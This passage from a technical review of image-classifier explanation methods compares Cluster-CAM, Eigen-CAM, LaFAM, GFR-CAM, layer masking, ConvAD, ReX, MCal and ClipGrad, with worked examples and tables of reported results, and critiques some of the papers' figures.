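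Shapley values handle both cases by averaging a channel's effect over all combinations of the other channels. Here they give each channel 0.5 under either head. *Grad-CAM for Visualizing Attention Regions of PCA and SVM Layers* (2025) lists two CAM methods based on Shapley values, Shap-CAM and Shapley-CAM. Calculating the values exactly is infeasible for 512 channels, so such methods have to approximate them.

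### Cluster-CAM: fewer passes by grouping channels

Many channels in a layer respond to similar places, so testing each one separately repeats much of the work. Eshghi and colleagues describe Ablation-CAM++ as grouping feature maps recursively and ablating the groups. If channels that can compensate for each other are in the same group, ablating them together may also reveal importance that ablating them one at a time would miss.

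Feng, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Cluster-CAM*, combined grouping with Score-CAM's way of masking the image. They sort the channels into a few clusters with K-means, which assigns each channel to the cluster with the most similar average map, updates the averages and repeats until nothing changes. They then multiply the image by each cluster's average map and run the network. The final map uses only the highest-scoring cluster, F_best, and the lowest-scoring one, F_worst:

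L = β · F_best − (1 − β) · F_worst, with β between 0 and 1.

With six clusters, this takes six passes instead of one per channel. The table gives Feng and colleagues' results on the ImageNet validation set. The 256 passes match the number of channels in AlexNet's last convolutional layer.

| Method | Average drop (%) | Increase in confidence (%) | Forward passes | Time relative to Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
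| Grad-CAM | 17.94 | 19.15 | 1 | 1 |
| Ablation-CAM | 12.38 | 24.67 | 256 | 28 |
| Score-CAM | 12.21 | 25.48 | 256 | 60 |
| Cluster-CAM | 11.60 | 26.10 | 6 | 5 |

Ablation-CAM is more clearly faster than Score-CAM than it is better, since it scores only 0.6 points higher on both measures. It takes about half as long for the same number of passes, probably because it can skip the early layers. For instance, a copy of one implementation on Hugging Face stores the target layer's activations and reuses them for every ablation.

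Subtracting the lowest-scoring cluster can sharpen a map, but Cluster-CAM does this even when every cluster supports the class. On a photograph of a guenon, an African monkey, the highest-scoring cluster covered the forehead and the lowest-scoring one covered the face, so the final map marked only the forehead. Feng and colleagues explain that a black face is typical of langurs, a different group of monkeys, but the face could have scored lowest and still supported the guenon class.

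The maps are also sensitive to the number of clusters. Feng and colleagues tried two to eight and recommend a middle value, although two worked best for a photograph of a beer. K-means can start from a random grouping, so the clusters and the resulting map may change from run to run.

### Eigen-CAM, LaFAM and GFR-CAM: maps without a class score

Some methods skip the extra passes and compute a map from the activations alone. *Eigen-CAM* (Bany Muhammad and Yeasin, 2020) uses principal component analysis to find the combination of channels that accounts for the most variation across locations. The map is still a weighted sum of feature maps, but the weights depend only on the feature maps. *LaFAM* (Karjauv and Albayrak, 2024) averages all the channels, which gives the equal-weight map that was missing from the tests of Score-CAM.

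Neither method uses the class weights, and the two-channel example shows the drawback of leaving them out. Each value below is relative to the brightest cell in its map, and Eigen-CAM is computed without first subtracting each channel's mean.

| Map | Top left | Top right | Each bottom cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAM, Grad-CAM, Recipro-CAM (raw scores) | 1 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Ablation-CAM | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
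| LaFAM | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Eigen-CAM | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The top left cell contributes most to the class score, but Eigen-CAM leaves it blank because channel 2 has more total activity. For another class with weights of 0 and 2, the CAM would mark only the bottom row, while the LaFAM and Eigen-CAM maps would not change.

*CAManim* (2023) shows the same failure on a photograph of a cat and a dog, where Eigen-CAM highlighted the dog when the target class was the cat. Bany Muhammad and Yeasin consider Eigen-CAM's robustness to classification errors in the dense layers a strength. It helps with finding objects, but a map that ignores the dense layers cannot explain errors that arise there.

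This loss hardly shows in tests on photographs of single objects, where a map with no information about the class can still score well on object focus. Karjauv and Albayrak compared LaFAM with Grad-CAM on ResNet-50, using only images with objects from a single class. On 11,294 ImageNet images, the map's peak fell on the object 90.67% of the time for LaFAM and 94.00% for Grad-CAM. On 753 PASCAL VOC images, LaFAM was slightly ahead, at 91.23% against 90.83%.

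Karjauv and Albayrak also show misclassified photographs, such as a bee that the network labelled "daisy", where LaFAM marks the correct object and Grad-CAM does not. But Grad-CAM was explaining the prediction "daisy", and the flower may be the right region for that. LaFAM makes more sense for networks trained without labels, which have no class score to explain. On two such networks, LaFAM with a single forward pass beat RELAX with 2,048 random masks on every measure of object focus.

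In *GFR-CAM*, Safavigerdini, Yaghooti and colleagues try to recover the objects that a single map leaves out. Their first map is analogous to Eigen-CAM's. They then subtract its contribution from the feature maps, make the next map from the strongest pattern that remains, and repeat. In the two-channel example, the second map would mark the top left cell. In their pictures, the first three maps pick out separate objects in a scene, or parts of one animal.

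Safavigerdini and colleagues present this as an improvement on principal component analysis, whose later components they say often degrade into noise. But of the versions they tried, they adopted the linear one, which took 0.45 seconds. In that version, each step subtracts the projection of the activations X onto the component v just found, leaving X − v(vᵀX). This is a standard way of computing principal components one after another, so apart from details such as subtracting the mean, the second and third maps should match Eigen-CAM's second and third components. Yet on a Swin Transformer, a network based on attention, they report an average drop of 80.43% for their second map and 91.31% for Eigen-CAM's, a difference the linear algebra doesn't explain.

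Their other results also call for caution. They list GFR-CAM's ADCC on ResNet-50 as 20.27, but their formula and the table's other columns give about 82. They also report ROAD, which they define as half the difference between the network's confidence after removing the least relevant pixels and its confidence after removing the most relevant ones. A good map should make that difference large, but they treat low values as better and count GFR-CAM's −58.7 on ResNet-50 as the best result.

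Extra maps also don't restore class specificity, because the procedure doesn't connect components to classes. As *CAManim* points out for Eigen-CAM, someone has to choose the component that matches the intended class, which requires knowing in advance where the object is.

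## Layer masking and Activation-Deactivation: carrying a mask through the network

Recipro-CAM and Ablation-CAM set activations to zero in a single layer. Layer masking and Activation-Deactivation start from a mask on the image and apply it again in successive layers, so that the network works mainly from the visible part. These two methods are ways of running a network on part of an image. They don't produce saliency maps themselves, but explainers such as LIME and ReX build their results from many such runs. Both methods use only forward passes and try to reduce missingness bias, the error that arises when a network reacts to a mask as if it were image content.

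### Mazes and crosswords

Jain and colleagues measured this bias by blacking out 16 × 16 patches of ImageNet photographs. When they hid a random half of each image, ResNet-50's predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, including "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". Even with only a quarter hidden, most predictions had little to do with the photograph. The predicted class often changed even when they blacked out the least important patches first.

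Errors in these predictions also affect the explainers that rely on them. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) divides the image into segments, hides random subsets of them and records the output each time. It then fits a linear model that predicts the output from which segments are visible, and uses each segment's coefficient as its importance score. Jain and colleagues ran LIME on ResNet-50 with eight mask colours and found that the top segments under different colours matched little better than random choices would. When they hid the segments that LIME ranked highest, the predictions changed about as fast as when they hid random segments.

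Vision transformers can avoid the problem because they process an image as separate patches, called tokens, and can leave some out. A convolutional network slides its filters over a complete grid, so every masked position has to contain some number. Retraining ResNet-50 on partly blacked-out images reduces the bias, but any explanation then describes the retrained network rather than the original.

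### Minimal sufficient pixel sets

ReX comes from Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*. It looks for a minimal sufficient pixel set, which is a set of pixels that is enough for the network to predict the original class when the reference replaces everything else. "Minimal" means that no smaller part of the set would also be enough. An exact search is intractable, so ReX approximates it:

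1. Divide the image at random into four parts and mask every combination of them.
2. Run the network on each masked image and note which ones keep the original class.
3. Divide the parts in the successful combinations further and repeat.
4. Start again from a new random division, 20 times by default. Pixels that appear often in successful combinations get a high score, called responsibility.
5. Add the pixels to a fully masked image, highest responsibility first, until the original class returns.

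According to *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026), the number of network runs in the first four steps grows at most in proportion to 2^s · n · N, where s is the number of parts in each division, n is the number of pixels and N is the number of random starts.

Users can also require a minimum confidence, set as a fraction γ of the full image's probability. In the bird example from the first section, the full image has a probability of 0.90. With γ = 0.5, the minimum is 0.45, and the head alone is enough at 0.60. With γ = 0.9, the minimum is 0.81, and the smallest set that qualifies is the head and body together, at 0.85.

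All of this depends on the reference, the value given to hidden pixels. By default, ReX sets them to zero after preprocessing. Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025) point out in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* that this makes nearly every masked image unlike anything in the training data. They compared 15 networks and found average set sizes from about 5% of the image for one ConvNext network to 25% for Inception-ResNet V2. They interpret a small set partly as a sign that the network handles masked images well. A large set may therefore mean that the network handles them poorly, rather than that its decision draws on much of the photograph.

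### How layer masking works

Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, wanted a convolutional network to do what a transformer does when it drops tokens. Greying out the image once is not enough, because after a few layers the grey region contains non-zero activations again. In layer masking, each layer therefore receives both its activations x and a mask m, with 1 for visible positions and 0 for hidden ones. A convolution or pooling layer with a k × k window works as follows:

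1. Multiply x by m, which sets the hidden positions to zero.
2. Fill each hidden position at the edge of the mask with the average of its visible neighbours. Count the filled positions as visible and repeat, k times in all. This is neighbour padding.
3. Apply the layer as usual.
4. Apply max pooling to the original mask m, with the layer's own window size and stride. An output position counts as visible if at least one position in its window was visible.

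At the next layer, step 1 removes everything outside the new mask. Operations that treat each position separately, such as the ReLU, need only step 1.

Neighbour padding prevents false edges. Suppose three visible cells along a straight vertical edge of the mask have the values 6, 4 and 2. The hidden cell beside the middle one becomes 4, so the values continue smoothly across the mask's edge. If it stayed at zero, edge-detecting filters would react to the sudden drop.

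Global average pooling needs a correction as well, because the hidden zeros would pull down the mean. Layer masking divides by the visible share:

pooled value = mean(x · m) / mean(m).

If 12 of 49 cells are visible and each has an activation of 2, the plain mean is 0.49 and the corrected one is 2.

### What layer masking improves

Layer masking kept ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy above 70% when a random half of the 16 × 16 patches was removed. Balasubramanian and Feizi removed patches in three orders and measured the area under the curve of accuracy against the fraction of patches removed.

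| Masking | Random order | Most important first | Least important first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.181 | 0.340 | 0.582 |
| Grey | 0.240 | 0.374 | 0.621 |
| Layer masking | 0.577 | 0.484 | 0.703 |

Removing the most important patches first should reduce accuracy more than removing random ones. The opposite happened when the removed patches were filled with black or grey, because important patches tend to lie together and leave one solid hole, while random patches are scattered like the black squares of a crossword. Layer masking restored the expected order, which is better evidence for the method than its higher accuracy alone.

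A mask's outline can reveal what it hides. For example, a black patch in the exact shape of a pair of sunglasses still looks like sunglasses. To test this effect, Balasubramanian and Feizi masked objects along their outlines, then swapped the quarters of each mask diagonally, so that the area stayed the same but the shape no longer matched the object. On average, layer masking gave the lowest accuracy with the intact masks and the highest with the rearranged ones, so it leaked the least information through the shape.

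The effect on LIME was large. The table gives results for ResNet-50 on 512 images with 16 × 16 patches as segments. Alignment is the cosine similarity between the LIME scores and the object's outline.

| Masking inside LIME | Accuracy after hiding the top 20 segments (lower is better) | Alignment (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.701 | 0.020 |
| Grey | 0.609 | 0.078 |
| Layer masking | 0.334 | 0.250 |

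Alignment measures object focus, not faithfulness, so the accuracy test is more relevant here. That test hides the top segments with grey, which if anything should favour the LIME scores computed with grey masks, but layer masking still did clearly better.

Most of the benefit depends on neighbour padding. Averaged over the removal orders and three ways of dividing the image, the area under the accuracy curve was 0.440 for grey, 0.450 for layer masking with zeros at the edge and 0.560 for the full method. Layer masking without neighbour padding thus achieved less than a tenth of the full method's gain over grey.

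Layer masking also loses its advantage on networks trained on images with grey patches, which some common data augmentations add. On a ResNet-50 trained this way, with patches removed in random order, filling them with grey scored 0.723 and layer masking scored 0.605. On EfficientNet the scores were 0.661 and 0.561. But Balasubramanian and Feizi found that these networks still used the mask's outline for some classes, such as sunglasses.

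### How ConvAD works

*Activation-Deactivation* (Chanchal, Kelly and Chockler, 2025) proposes switching off the parts of the network that correspond to hidden pixels. ConvAD, the version for convolutional networks, takes the original image and a mask, and needs no retraining.

At each convolution, ConvAD also passes the mask through an averaging kernel, which has the same size as the layer's filter and 1/(number of cells) in every cell. The result is the visible share of each window, Φ. A threshold τ turns these shares back into a mask of ones and zeros:

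new mask(a, b) = 1 if Φ(a, b) > τ, and 0 otherwise.

ConvAD multiplies the activations by the current mask at points called checkpoints. There is one just before each new convolution, and one before and one after any operation that changes the size of the grid, such as pooling.

Chanchal and colleagues prove that ConvAD leaves the network's output unchanged when nothing is hidden. If every position is visible, every share is 1, the new mask is all ones, and multiplying by it has no effect. The theorem covers only complete images, where painting hidden pixels grey would also change nothing, so it does not support their broader claim that ConvAD leaves the network's decision-making unaltered.

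The proof also assumes that every window is full. At the corner of a grid padded with zeros, a 3 × 3 window contains only 4 real cells, so its share is 4/9 even when all of them are visible. A threshold of τ = 0.5 would switch that corner off. The experiments all use τ = 0, which avoids this.

### How the visible area grows at τ = 0

Take a 9 × 9 image in which only the central 3 × 3 block is visible (rows and columns 4 to 6), and a network with two 3 × 3 convolutions. The convolutions move one cell at a time and keep the grid at 9 × 9. After the first one, the averaging kernel gives these shares, with zeros everywhere else:

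| | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 | Column 6 | Column 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 3 | 1/9 | 2/9 | 3/9 | 2/9 | 1/9 |
| Row 4 | 2/9 | 4/9 | 6/9 | 4/9 | 2/9 |
| Row 5 | 3/9 | 6/9 | 9/9 | 6/9 | 3/9 |
| Row 6 | 2/9 | 4/9 | 6/9 | 4/9 | 2/9 |
| Row 7 | 1/9 | 2/9 | 3/9 | 2/9 | 1/9 |

At τ = 0, every cell with a share above zero stays on, so the visible area grows from 3 × 3 to 5 × 5. The second convolution extends it to 7 × 7, and a third would cover the whole grid. Higher thresholds give very different results:

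| τ | Cells visible at the start | After one convolution | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 25 | 49 |
| 0.4 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 9 | 5 | 1 |

The ConvAD paper describes τ = 0 in two conflicting ways. In one place it says this setting switches off only fully masked regions, which matches the calculation. Elsewhere it calls 0 the strictest setting, but 0 is the most lenient threshold because it switches off the fewest activations. It is strict only in that it never discards an activation that depends on a visible pixel. A high threshold removes more of the hidden image but soon erases the visible part too. At τ = 0.5, nothing in the example would survive a third convolution.

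Activations near the edge of the mask mix visible and hidden content, an effect Chanchal and colleagues call leakage. As printed, their algorithm applies the first convolution to the complete image and multiplies by the mask afterwards. The 25 cells that stay on in the example therefore depend on a 7 × 7 area of the original image, which includes 40 hidden pixels. If the software sets hidden pixels to zero first, their content cannot leak, but the outline of the mask still can. Scattered masks make leakage worse because they have more edges.

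In a simple chain of convolutions, ConvAD at τ = 0 and layer masking pass on the same mask, because both keep a position visible if any part of its window is visible, which is equivalent to max pooling the mask. At the mask's edge, layer masking fills in values from the neighbours, whereas ConvAD leaves zeros. ConvAD's formula also has no correction for the final average.

Where a shortcut in ResNet-50 rejoins the main path, layer masking multiplies the masks of the two branches. The shortcut's mask has not grown, so the product cancels the growth within that block. Layer masking therefore keeps a much tighter mask in ResNet-50 than the 9 × 9 example suggests.

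### ConvAD's results on robustness

Chanchal and colleagues tested ResNet-50, RegNetY-12GF and EfficientNet-V2 on 150 images each from ImageNet, ImageNet-V2 (a newer test set) and PASCAL VOC. An earlier version of the paper also used Caltech-256. They searched for sufficient pixel sets with ConvAD and with four fixed mask values (minimum, maximum, zero and average), at confidence thresholds γ from 0 to 0.9.

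They then pasted each set onto 100 other backgrounds, which were either plain colours or photographs from other classes. They measured robustness as the share of these new images that the network assigned to the original class. A set that works only because of one mask colour should have low robustness.

On plain colours, ConvAD's sets beat those from the best fixed value by 30–40%, and the largest improvement in the paper is 62.5%. The advantage was clearest on RegNetY and EfficientNet-V2, while results on Caltech-256 were more mixed at low confidence. No fixed value was best everywhere, so ConvAD at least saves the user from choosing one. In one photograph of an ibex, ConvAD's set contained the head and horns, while the sets from the fixed values contained mostly small pieces of background.

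Robustness was much lower on photographs. Even at γ = 0.9, only about 20% of the images with a ConvAD set pasted in received the original class, so the supposedly sufficient pixels usually did not outweigh an ordinary background. Chanchal and colleagues explain that a plain colour gives the network no strong prediction, so almost any evidence can determine the predicted class, whereas a photograph already supports a class of its own. This is a fair explanation, but it also means that the high scores on plain colours come from an easy test.

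### Larger sets, and some far too large

ConvAD's sets are also larger, which makes the robustness results harder to interpret. A larger set hides more of the new background and gives the network more to recognise. The table shows the average size of sets found with ReX on ImageNet at γ = 0.9, as a percentage of the image.

| Masking | ResNet-50 | EfficientNet-V2 | RegNetY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 10.97 | 17.40 | 6.29 |
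| Average | 13.04 | 17.35 | 6.70 |
| Minimum | 20.27 | 18.29 | 10.16 |
| Maximum | 21.84 | 18.54 | 9.68 |
| ConvAD | 23.78 | 26.70 | 15.92 |
| Layer masking | 7.66 | 19.21 | 15.11 |
| Layer masking, ablated | 69.25 | 73.67 | 35.52 |

Chanchal and colleagues see the larger sets as an advantage because people may not trust an explanation made of a few scattered pixels, but they did not test this with users. Comparing sets of equal size would show whether ConvAD picks better pixels or just more of them. The same problem affects tests of transfer between models, which show one network a set found on another, because a larger cut-out helps there too, whatever its quality.

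The last row covers an ablated version of layer masking, with one component removed. Its sets take up more than two-thirds of the image on two of the three networks, so they explain very little. But when Grad-CAM ranked the pixels instead of ReX, the average set on ResNet-50 took up only 6.61% of the image, and with LIME it took up 3.01%.

These averages may come from only a few images. On ResNet-50, ConvAD found a set within a given range of confidence about 13 times as often as the ablated form and about twice as often as full layer masking. The LIME average for the ablated form also changed only from 3.00% to 3.01% when the required confidence rose from none to 90% of the original.

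If the missing component is neighbour padding, as in Balasubramanian and Feizi's own ablation, the result is even harder to explain. That version would pass on much the same mask as ConvAD at τ = 0 and would also leave zeros at the edge, yet its sets on ResNet-50 are three times as large. Details such as the final average or the handling of shortcuts would then have a large effect.

Removing the mask colour also doesn't make the result independent of the masking method. Chanchal and colleagues measured overlap with the Dice score, which is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas. For ReX on ResNet-50 and ImageNet, sets from different fixed values had an average Dice score of 0.498. ConvAD's sets scored 0.439 against those, but only 0.237 against sets from the two forms of layer masking. Part of this gap comes from the difference in size, since two sets of different sizes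 cannot reach a Dice score of 1. On RegNetY, ConvAD's sets instead scored 0.233 against the fixed-value sets and 0.529 against the layer-masking sets.

### Noise as removable pixels

Chanchal and colleagues also measure noise, which they define as the share of an explanation that one can delete without losing the original class. This differs from speckle or sampling noise. A minimal set scores 0. If the bird explanation consisted of the head, the body and the branch, all the same size, two-thirds of it would be noise, because the head alone would be enough for the class.

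This is a useful check on ReX, whose sets are only approximately minimal, but it works less well for sets chosen for high confidence. At γ = 0.9, the bird explanation needs both the head and the body. Deleting the body leaves the class unchanged, so the check would count half of the set as noise, even though that half is necessary for the required confidence.

An explanation with a noise score of 0 can also still be unfaithful. If a small piece of background produces the right class only because of the mask colour around it, deleting any part of it may change the predicted class, and the piece then counts as free of noise. Deleting pixels means replacing them or switching them off, so the score depends on the masking method it is used to evaluate.

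### Access to the network, and a correction from outside

ReX and LIME normally need only a network's inputs and outputs, but using them with layer masking or ConvAD requires changing how the network computes its layers. Layer masking and ConvAD also exist only for convolutional networks. Chanchal and colleagues say that extending their approach to other architectures is straightforward, but they did not test this.

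They also report no insertion or deletion scores, so their results cannot be compared with those of RISE or Score-CAM. Masking artefacts affect those scores too, but without the scores or a test on a network whose evidence is known, the case for ConvAD depends mainly on robustness, which favours large sets.

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, correct the outputs and leave the layers alone. They measure missingness bias by comparing how often the network predicts each class on whole images, p_c, and on masked ones, q_c:

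bias = Σ q_c · ln(q_c / p_c), summed over all classes.

The bias is 0 if masking leaves the class frequencies unchanged. If a network predicts two classes equally often on whole images but in a ratio of 9 to 1 on masked ones, the bias is 0.37.

MCal replaces the class scores z of a masked image with Wz + b. It learns W and b from pairs of whole and masked images, so that the corrected scores give the class the network predicts for the whole image. On brain scans, for example, blacking out irrelevant areas could change a prediction from "tumour" to "healthy" even though the tumour was still visible. MCal can shift the scores back without access to the network's layers.

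Sridhar and colleagues report that MCal often reduces the bias at least as much as retraining or changing the architecture, although retraining did best on the brain scans. Their image tests used a vision transformer and small sets of medical classes. For the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, W and b would contain 1,001,000 numbers, and Sridhar and colleagues warn of overfitting when there are many classes. MCal also uses only the final scores, so it cannot distinguish two different photographs if scattered patches make both produce the same "crossword puzzle" scores.

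## Holding activations near their clean values: ClipGrad

ClipGrad uses gradients, but it belongs here because Zhang and McMillan ran the same optimiser with and without a constraint on activations, which shows how the constraint affects the map. Comparing RISE, Score-CAM and Recipro-CAM cannot show this because those methods differ in masks, weights and resolution all at once.

The ClipGrad constraint holds activations near their clean values, which are the values units take on the original image. It compares each unit with its own clean value, whereas layer masking and ConvAD switch activations off according to the outline of the mask. Zhang and McMillan (revised 2026) use the name Faithfulness-guided Ensemble Interpretation (FEI) for the optimiser and the constraint together.

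### EQO: searching for masks with a high insertion score

Ensemble Quantile Optimization (EQO), the optimiser, searches for the best pixels to show at five levels q (10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the image) in order to achieve a high insertion score.

1. Give every pixel p a mask value α_q(p) between 0 (hidden) and 1 (visible).
2. Mix the image x with a reference R, here an image of a single random colour: x_q = α_q · x + (1 − α_q) · R.
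3. Run the network on x_q and compute the loss L_q = −f_c(x_q) + β · | Σ α_q(p) − q · N |, where f_c is the output for the class and N is the number of pixels.
4. Backpropagate the loss to the mask, adjust the mask to lower the loss, and repeat 100 times for each level.
5. Average the five masks to get the saliency map.

The first term of the loss rewards a high class output. The second, an area penalty, grows when the mask shows more or less of the image than its level specifies.

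The masks are nested because EQO makes each one by adding non-negative amounts to the mask before it. A pixel visible at 10% stays visible at 30% and above. A pixel that is fully visible at all five levels scores 1 in the final map, while one that first appears at 50% is visible in three of the five masks and scores 0.6.

Removing the area penalty lowered the insertion score on VGG16 and ImageNet from 0.512 to 0.127 under the stricter of the two ClipGrad rules. When Zhang and McMillan instead replaced the five levels with one mask and a general penalty on its size, the best of three penalty strengths scored 0.464. The number of levels mattered little, since three, five and nine levels gave insertion scores within 0.023 of each other.

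EQO runs five levels of 100 steps each, so it takes 500 forward and 500 backward passes. This is more computation than Score-CAM's 513 forward passes on VGG16.

This loss doesn't constrain how the network arrives at the class. A mask for a 224 × 224 image has 50,176 adjustable values, and the optimiser can create edges and textures that aren't in the photograph by making some pixels slightly darker or more faded than their neighbours. If those patterns raise the class output, the loss falls. Zhang and McMillan call this pathway rerouting. The network gives the masked image the right class, but through different activations from those the original image produces.

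### FGVis and the black image

Wagner, Köhler and colleagues (2019) point out in *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* that searching for a mask is computationally similar to an adversarial attack. Earlier methods had used coarse or smoothed masks to defend against this, but such masks make the map smooth whatever the network does.

Their own method, FGVis, instead limits the activations. A unit may be active on the masked image only if it was also active on the original, and no more strongly. In a ReLU network, where h(x) is a unit's clean value and h(e) its value on the masked image, the bound is

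0 ≤ h(e) ≤ h(x).

Wagner and colleagues reason that if each unit signals a feature at some location, a masked image whose activations stay within the bound can contain only features that the original has at the same location.

One way to impose the bound is to clip activations directly, replacing h(e) with the smaller of h(e) and h(x) at every layer. Wagner and colleagues rejected this because it changes the network they wanted to explain. Instead, they left the forward pass alone and, during optimisation, discarded the gradient at any unit outside its bounds. But clipping activations directly needs no derivatives, so in principle it could be combined with RISE's random masks or Score-CAM's channel masks.

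To test the bound, they took 1,000 ImageNet photographs that the network classified with very high confidence. For each photograph, they searched for a mask that would make the network predict the class it had given the lowest probability. Without the bound, the search succeeded every time on AlexNet, VGG16, ResNet-50 and GoogLeNet. With it, the search succeeded on 0.2% of photographs for VGG16 and on none for the other three.

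In a further test, they replaced the photograph with an entirely black image and searched for a mask that would produce each of 998 ImageNet classes in turn. A mask can draw on a black image because hidden pixels take the colour of the reference, which is grey in FGVis. The mask can therefore make each pixel any shade between grey and black, and it can also make colours because FGVis masks red, green and blue separately. The search again succeeded every time without the bound and at most 0.1% of the time with it.

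An experiment with FGVis shows how to check such maps without masking anything. On VGG16, its explanations of school buses were dominated by yellow, while those of minivans consisted mostly of edges in no consistent colour. Wagner and colleagues then swapped the colour channels of whole photographs. VGG16 still recognised 83.3% of the minivans it had previously classified correctly, but only 8.3% of the school buses. The samples are small (21 minivans and 42 school buses), but the difference is large and consistent with the maps.

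### What the ClipGrad rules block

ClipGrad also leaves the forward pass unchanged and filters the gradients. If the gradient γ of the loss at a unit is positive, lowering the activation would reduce the loss, and if γ is negative, raising it would. ClipGrad sets γ to zero if the rule forbids moving the activation in the direction that reduces the loss, and otherwise passes γ on unchanged.

Value Matching (VM) blocks any update that would move a unit further from its clean value. Inactivated Binary Matching (IBM) is looser and blocks only increases in units that were off on the original image. Activated Value Matching (AVM) blocks only decreases below the clean value. The table shows which updates each rule blocks for a single unit, with the FGVis rule for comparison.

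| Clean value | Current value | VM blocks | IBM blocks | AVM blocks | FGVis blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | decrease | nothing | decrease | nothing |
| 2 | 2.5 | increase | nothing | nothing | both |
| 0 | 0 | decrease | increase | decrease | nothing |
| 0 | 0.5 | increase | increase | nothing | both |

If a unit has a clean value of 2 and has fallen to 1.5 on the masked image, VM stops the optimiser from pushing it lower but lets it rise back towards 2. If the unit has risen to 2.5, VM blocks a further increase but allows a decrease. IBM allows increases and decreases in both cases, because the unit was on in the original image. At 2.5, the FGVis rule discards the gradient even if it would bring the unit back within its bounds.

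In the row with two zeros, VM allows the increase because it blocks only decreases when the current and clean values are equal. Once the unit exceeds 0, VM blocks further increases, whereas IBM blocks the increase from the start. In practice the difference may be small, because a ReLU that is off passes no gradient back anyway. Such a unit usually switches on as a side effect of a change driven by the gradients of other units.

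VM can be derived from a loss that penalises distance from the clean values. Suppose the loss has an extra term for each unit,

|γ| · |h(e) − h(x)|,

in which |γ| stands for the unit's relevance to the class and counts as a fixed number. The gradient of this term is |γ| if the unit is above its clean value and −|γ| if it is below. Let γ be 0.3, so that the optimiser wants to lower the activation. If the current value is 1.5 and the clean value 2, the extra term contributes −0.3, and the total is 0. If the current value is 2.5, it contributes +0.3, and the total is 0.6. The pull towards the clean value is always exactly as strong as the push from the class output, so the two either cancel or double. The doubling only changes the step size.

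This makes the rule simple, since there is no weight to tune, but it depends on the extra term having a weight of exactly 1. With a weight of 0.5, the update at 1.5 would only be halved. The cancellation also removes the relevance factor, so VM treats a unit that hardly affects the class the same as one that decides it.

Neither rule guarantees that activations stay near their clean values, because the optimiser changes pixels and each pixel affects thousands of units. Brightening a pixel may help one unit but also switch on another that should stay off. ClipGrad stops the second unit from influencing the update, but the update still affects that unit. Hiding 90% of an image will also change most activations a great deal under either rule.

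### Connected regions instead of scattered pixels

Zhang and McMillan measured spatial coherence on 100 photographs with VGG16. They selected the top 20% of pixels in each map, found the largest connected region among them and divided its size by the number of selected pixels. A map counts as fragmented if the result is below 0.25. For a larger set of photographs, the table also shows how closely the activations in the last convolutional layer matched their clean values. MSE is the mean squared difference between the two sets of activations, and cosine similarity is 1 if they have the same pattern.

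| Constraint | Largest region | Fragmented maps | MSE | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VM | 0.757 | 0 of 300 | 0.545 | 0.688 |
| IBM | 0.612 | 23 of 300 | 0.629 | 0.658 |
| None | 0.024 | 100 of 100 | 3.619 | 0.344 |

In a 224 × 224 image, the top 20% is about 10,000 pixels. With VM, the largest region contains about 7,600 of them. Without a constraint, it contains about 240, the area of a square 15 or 16 pixels wide. The rest are scattered over the image in smaller pieces.

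This comparison is the clearest evidence so far that constraining activations makes maps more coherent. CAM and RISE produce smooth maps because they enlarge coarse grids, but EQO uses neither a coarse grid nor a smoothing term, with or without the constraint. The network, loss and number of steps are also the same in both versions. The comparison also shows that gradients alone don't explain the scattered pixels, since both versions of the optimiser use them.

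*Activation Matching for Explanation Generation* (Suhail, Anand and Sethi, 2025) describes a related method, but the compactness of its masks cannot be credited to activation matching alone. The method trains a small network to produce a mask, with a loss that matches the activations of the masked image to those of the clean image at five layers of ResNet-18. The loss also includes a smoothness term, the total variation penalty, which adds up the differences between neighbouring mask values and so favours compact regions. Other terms favour a small area and a prediction that survives changes to the background. One of the resulting masks covers about 2% of a photograph of an otter. When Suhail and colleagues changed the weights of the area and smoothness terms, the mask for a dog grew from a small patch to the whole animal. The same limitation applies to *Med-CAM* (2026), which uses the same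 matching loss on medical images.

The better activation match in the table is less surprising than the coherence, because the rules are designed to produce that match. Grad-CAM++ maps also matched activations better than IBM's on VGG16, with an MSE of 0.573, even though Grad-CAM++ doesn't constrain activations. Showing a photograph in large connected pieces seems to preserve many activations by itself.

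ClipGrad's coherence may come from the activations it protects or simply from the gradients it discards. RectGrad also discards gradients, and its maps looked clean partly because they reproduced the input image. Zhang and McMillan compare IBM with Guided Backpropagation, which drops negative gradients at every ReLU. Discarding the same share of gradients at random would help separate the two explanations.

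ClipGrad has an advantage over RectGrad here because EQO runs the network again at every step, so the last layers still determine which masks succeed. Zhang and McMillan randomised VGG16's layers from the output down and ran IBM on a photograph of a sea lion. The sea lion gradually disappeared from the map, leaving only noise, although edges lasted longer than the overall shape. This is the desired behaviour, but a single picture is weak evidence.

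### The price in insertion score

Unconstrained EQO had the highest insertion scores in the study, which is unsurprising because it optimises almost exactly what insertion measures. Among the constrained versions, IBM scored highest and VM somewhat lower. This order is the reverse of the ranking by coherence, as the maps from unconstrained EQO were fragmented on all 100 photographs and those from VM were never fragmented.

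This is a real loss if unconstrained EQO scored higher by finding important pixels that the constraint forces the optimiser to miss. If it scored higher by drawing patterns that fool the network, the extra points are not evidence of a better map. The black-image test and a test that removes channels help to distinguish these cases.

### The black-image test

Zhang and McMillan repeated Wagner and colleagues' test with EQO. The table shows the percentage of target classes that the optimiser produced from an all-black image, where lower is better.

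| Network | No constraint | VM | IBM | AVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 92.8 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 93.8 |
| VGG16 | 94.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 95.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 97.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| GoogLeNet | 97.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

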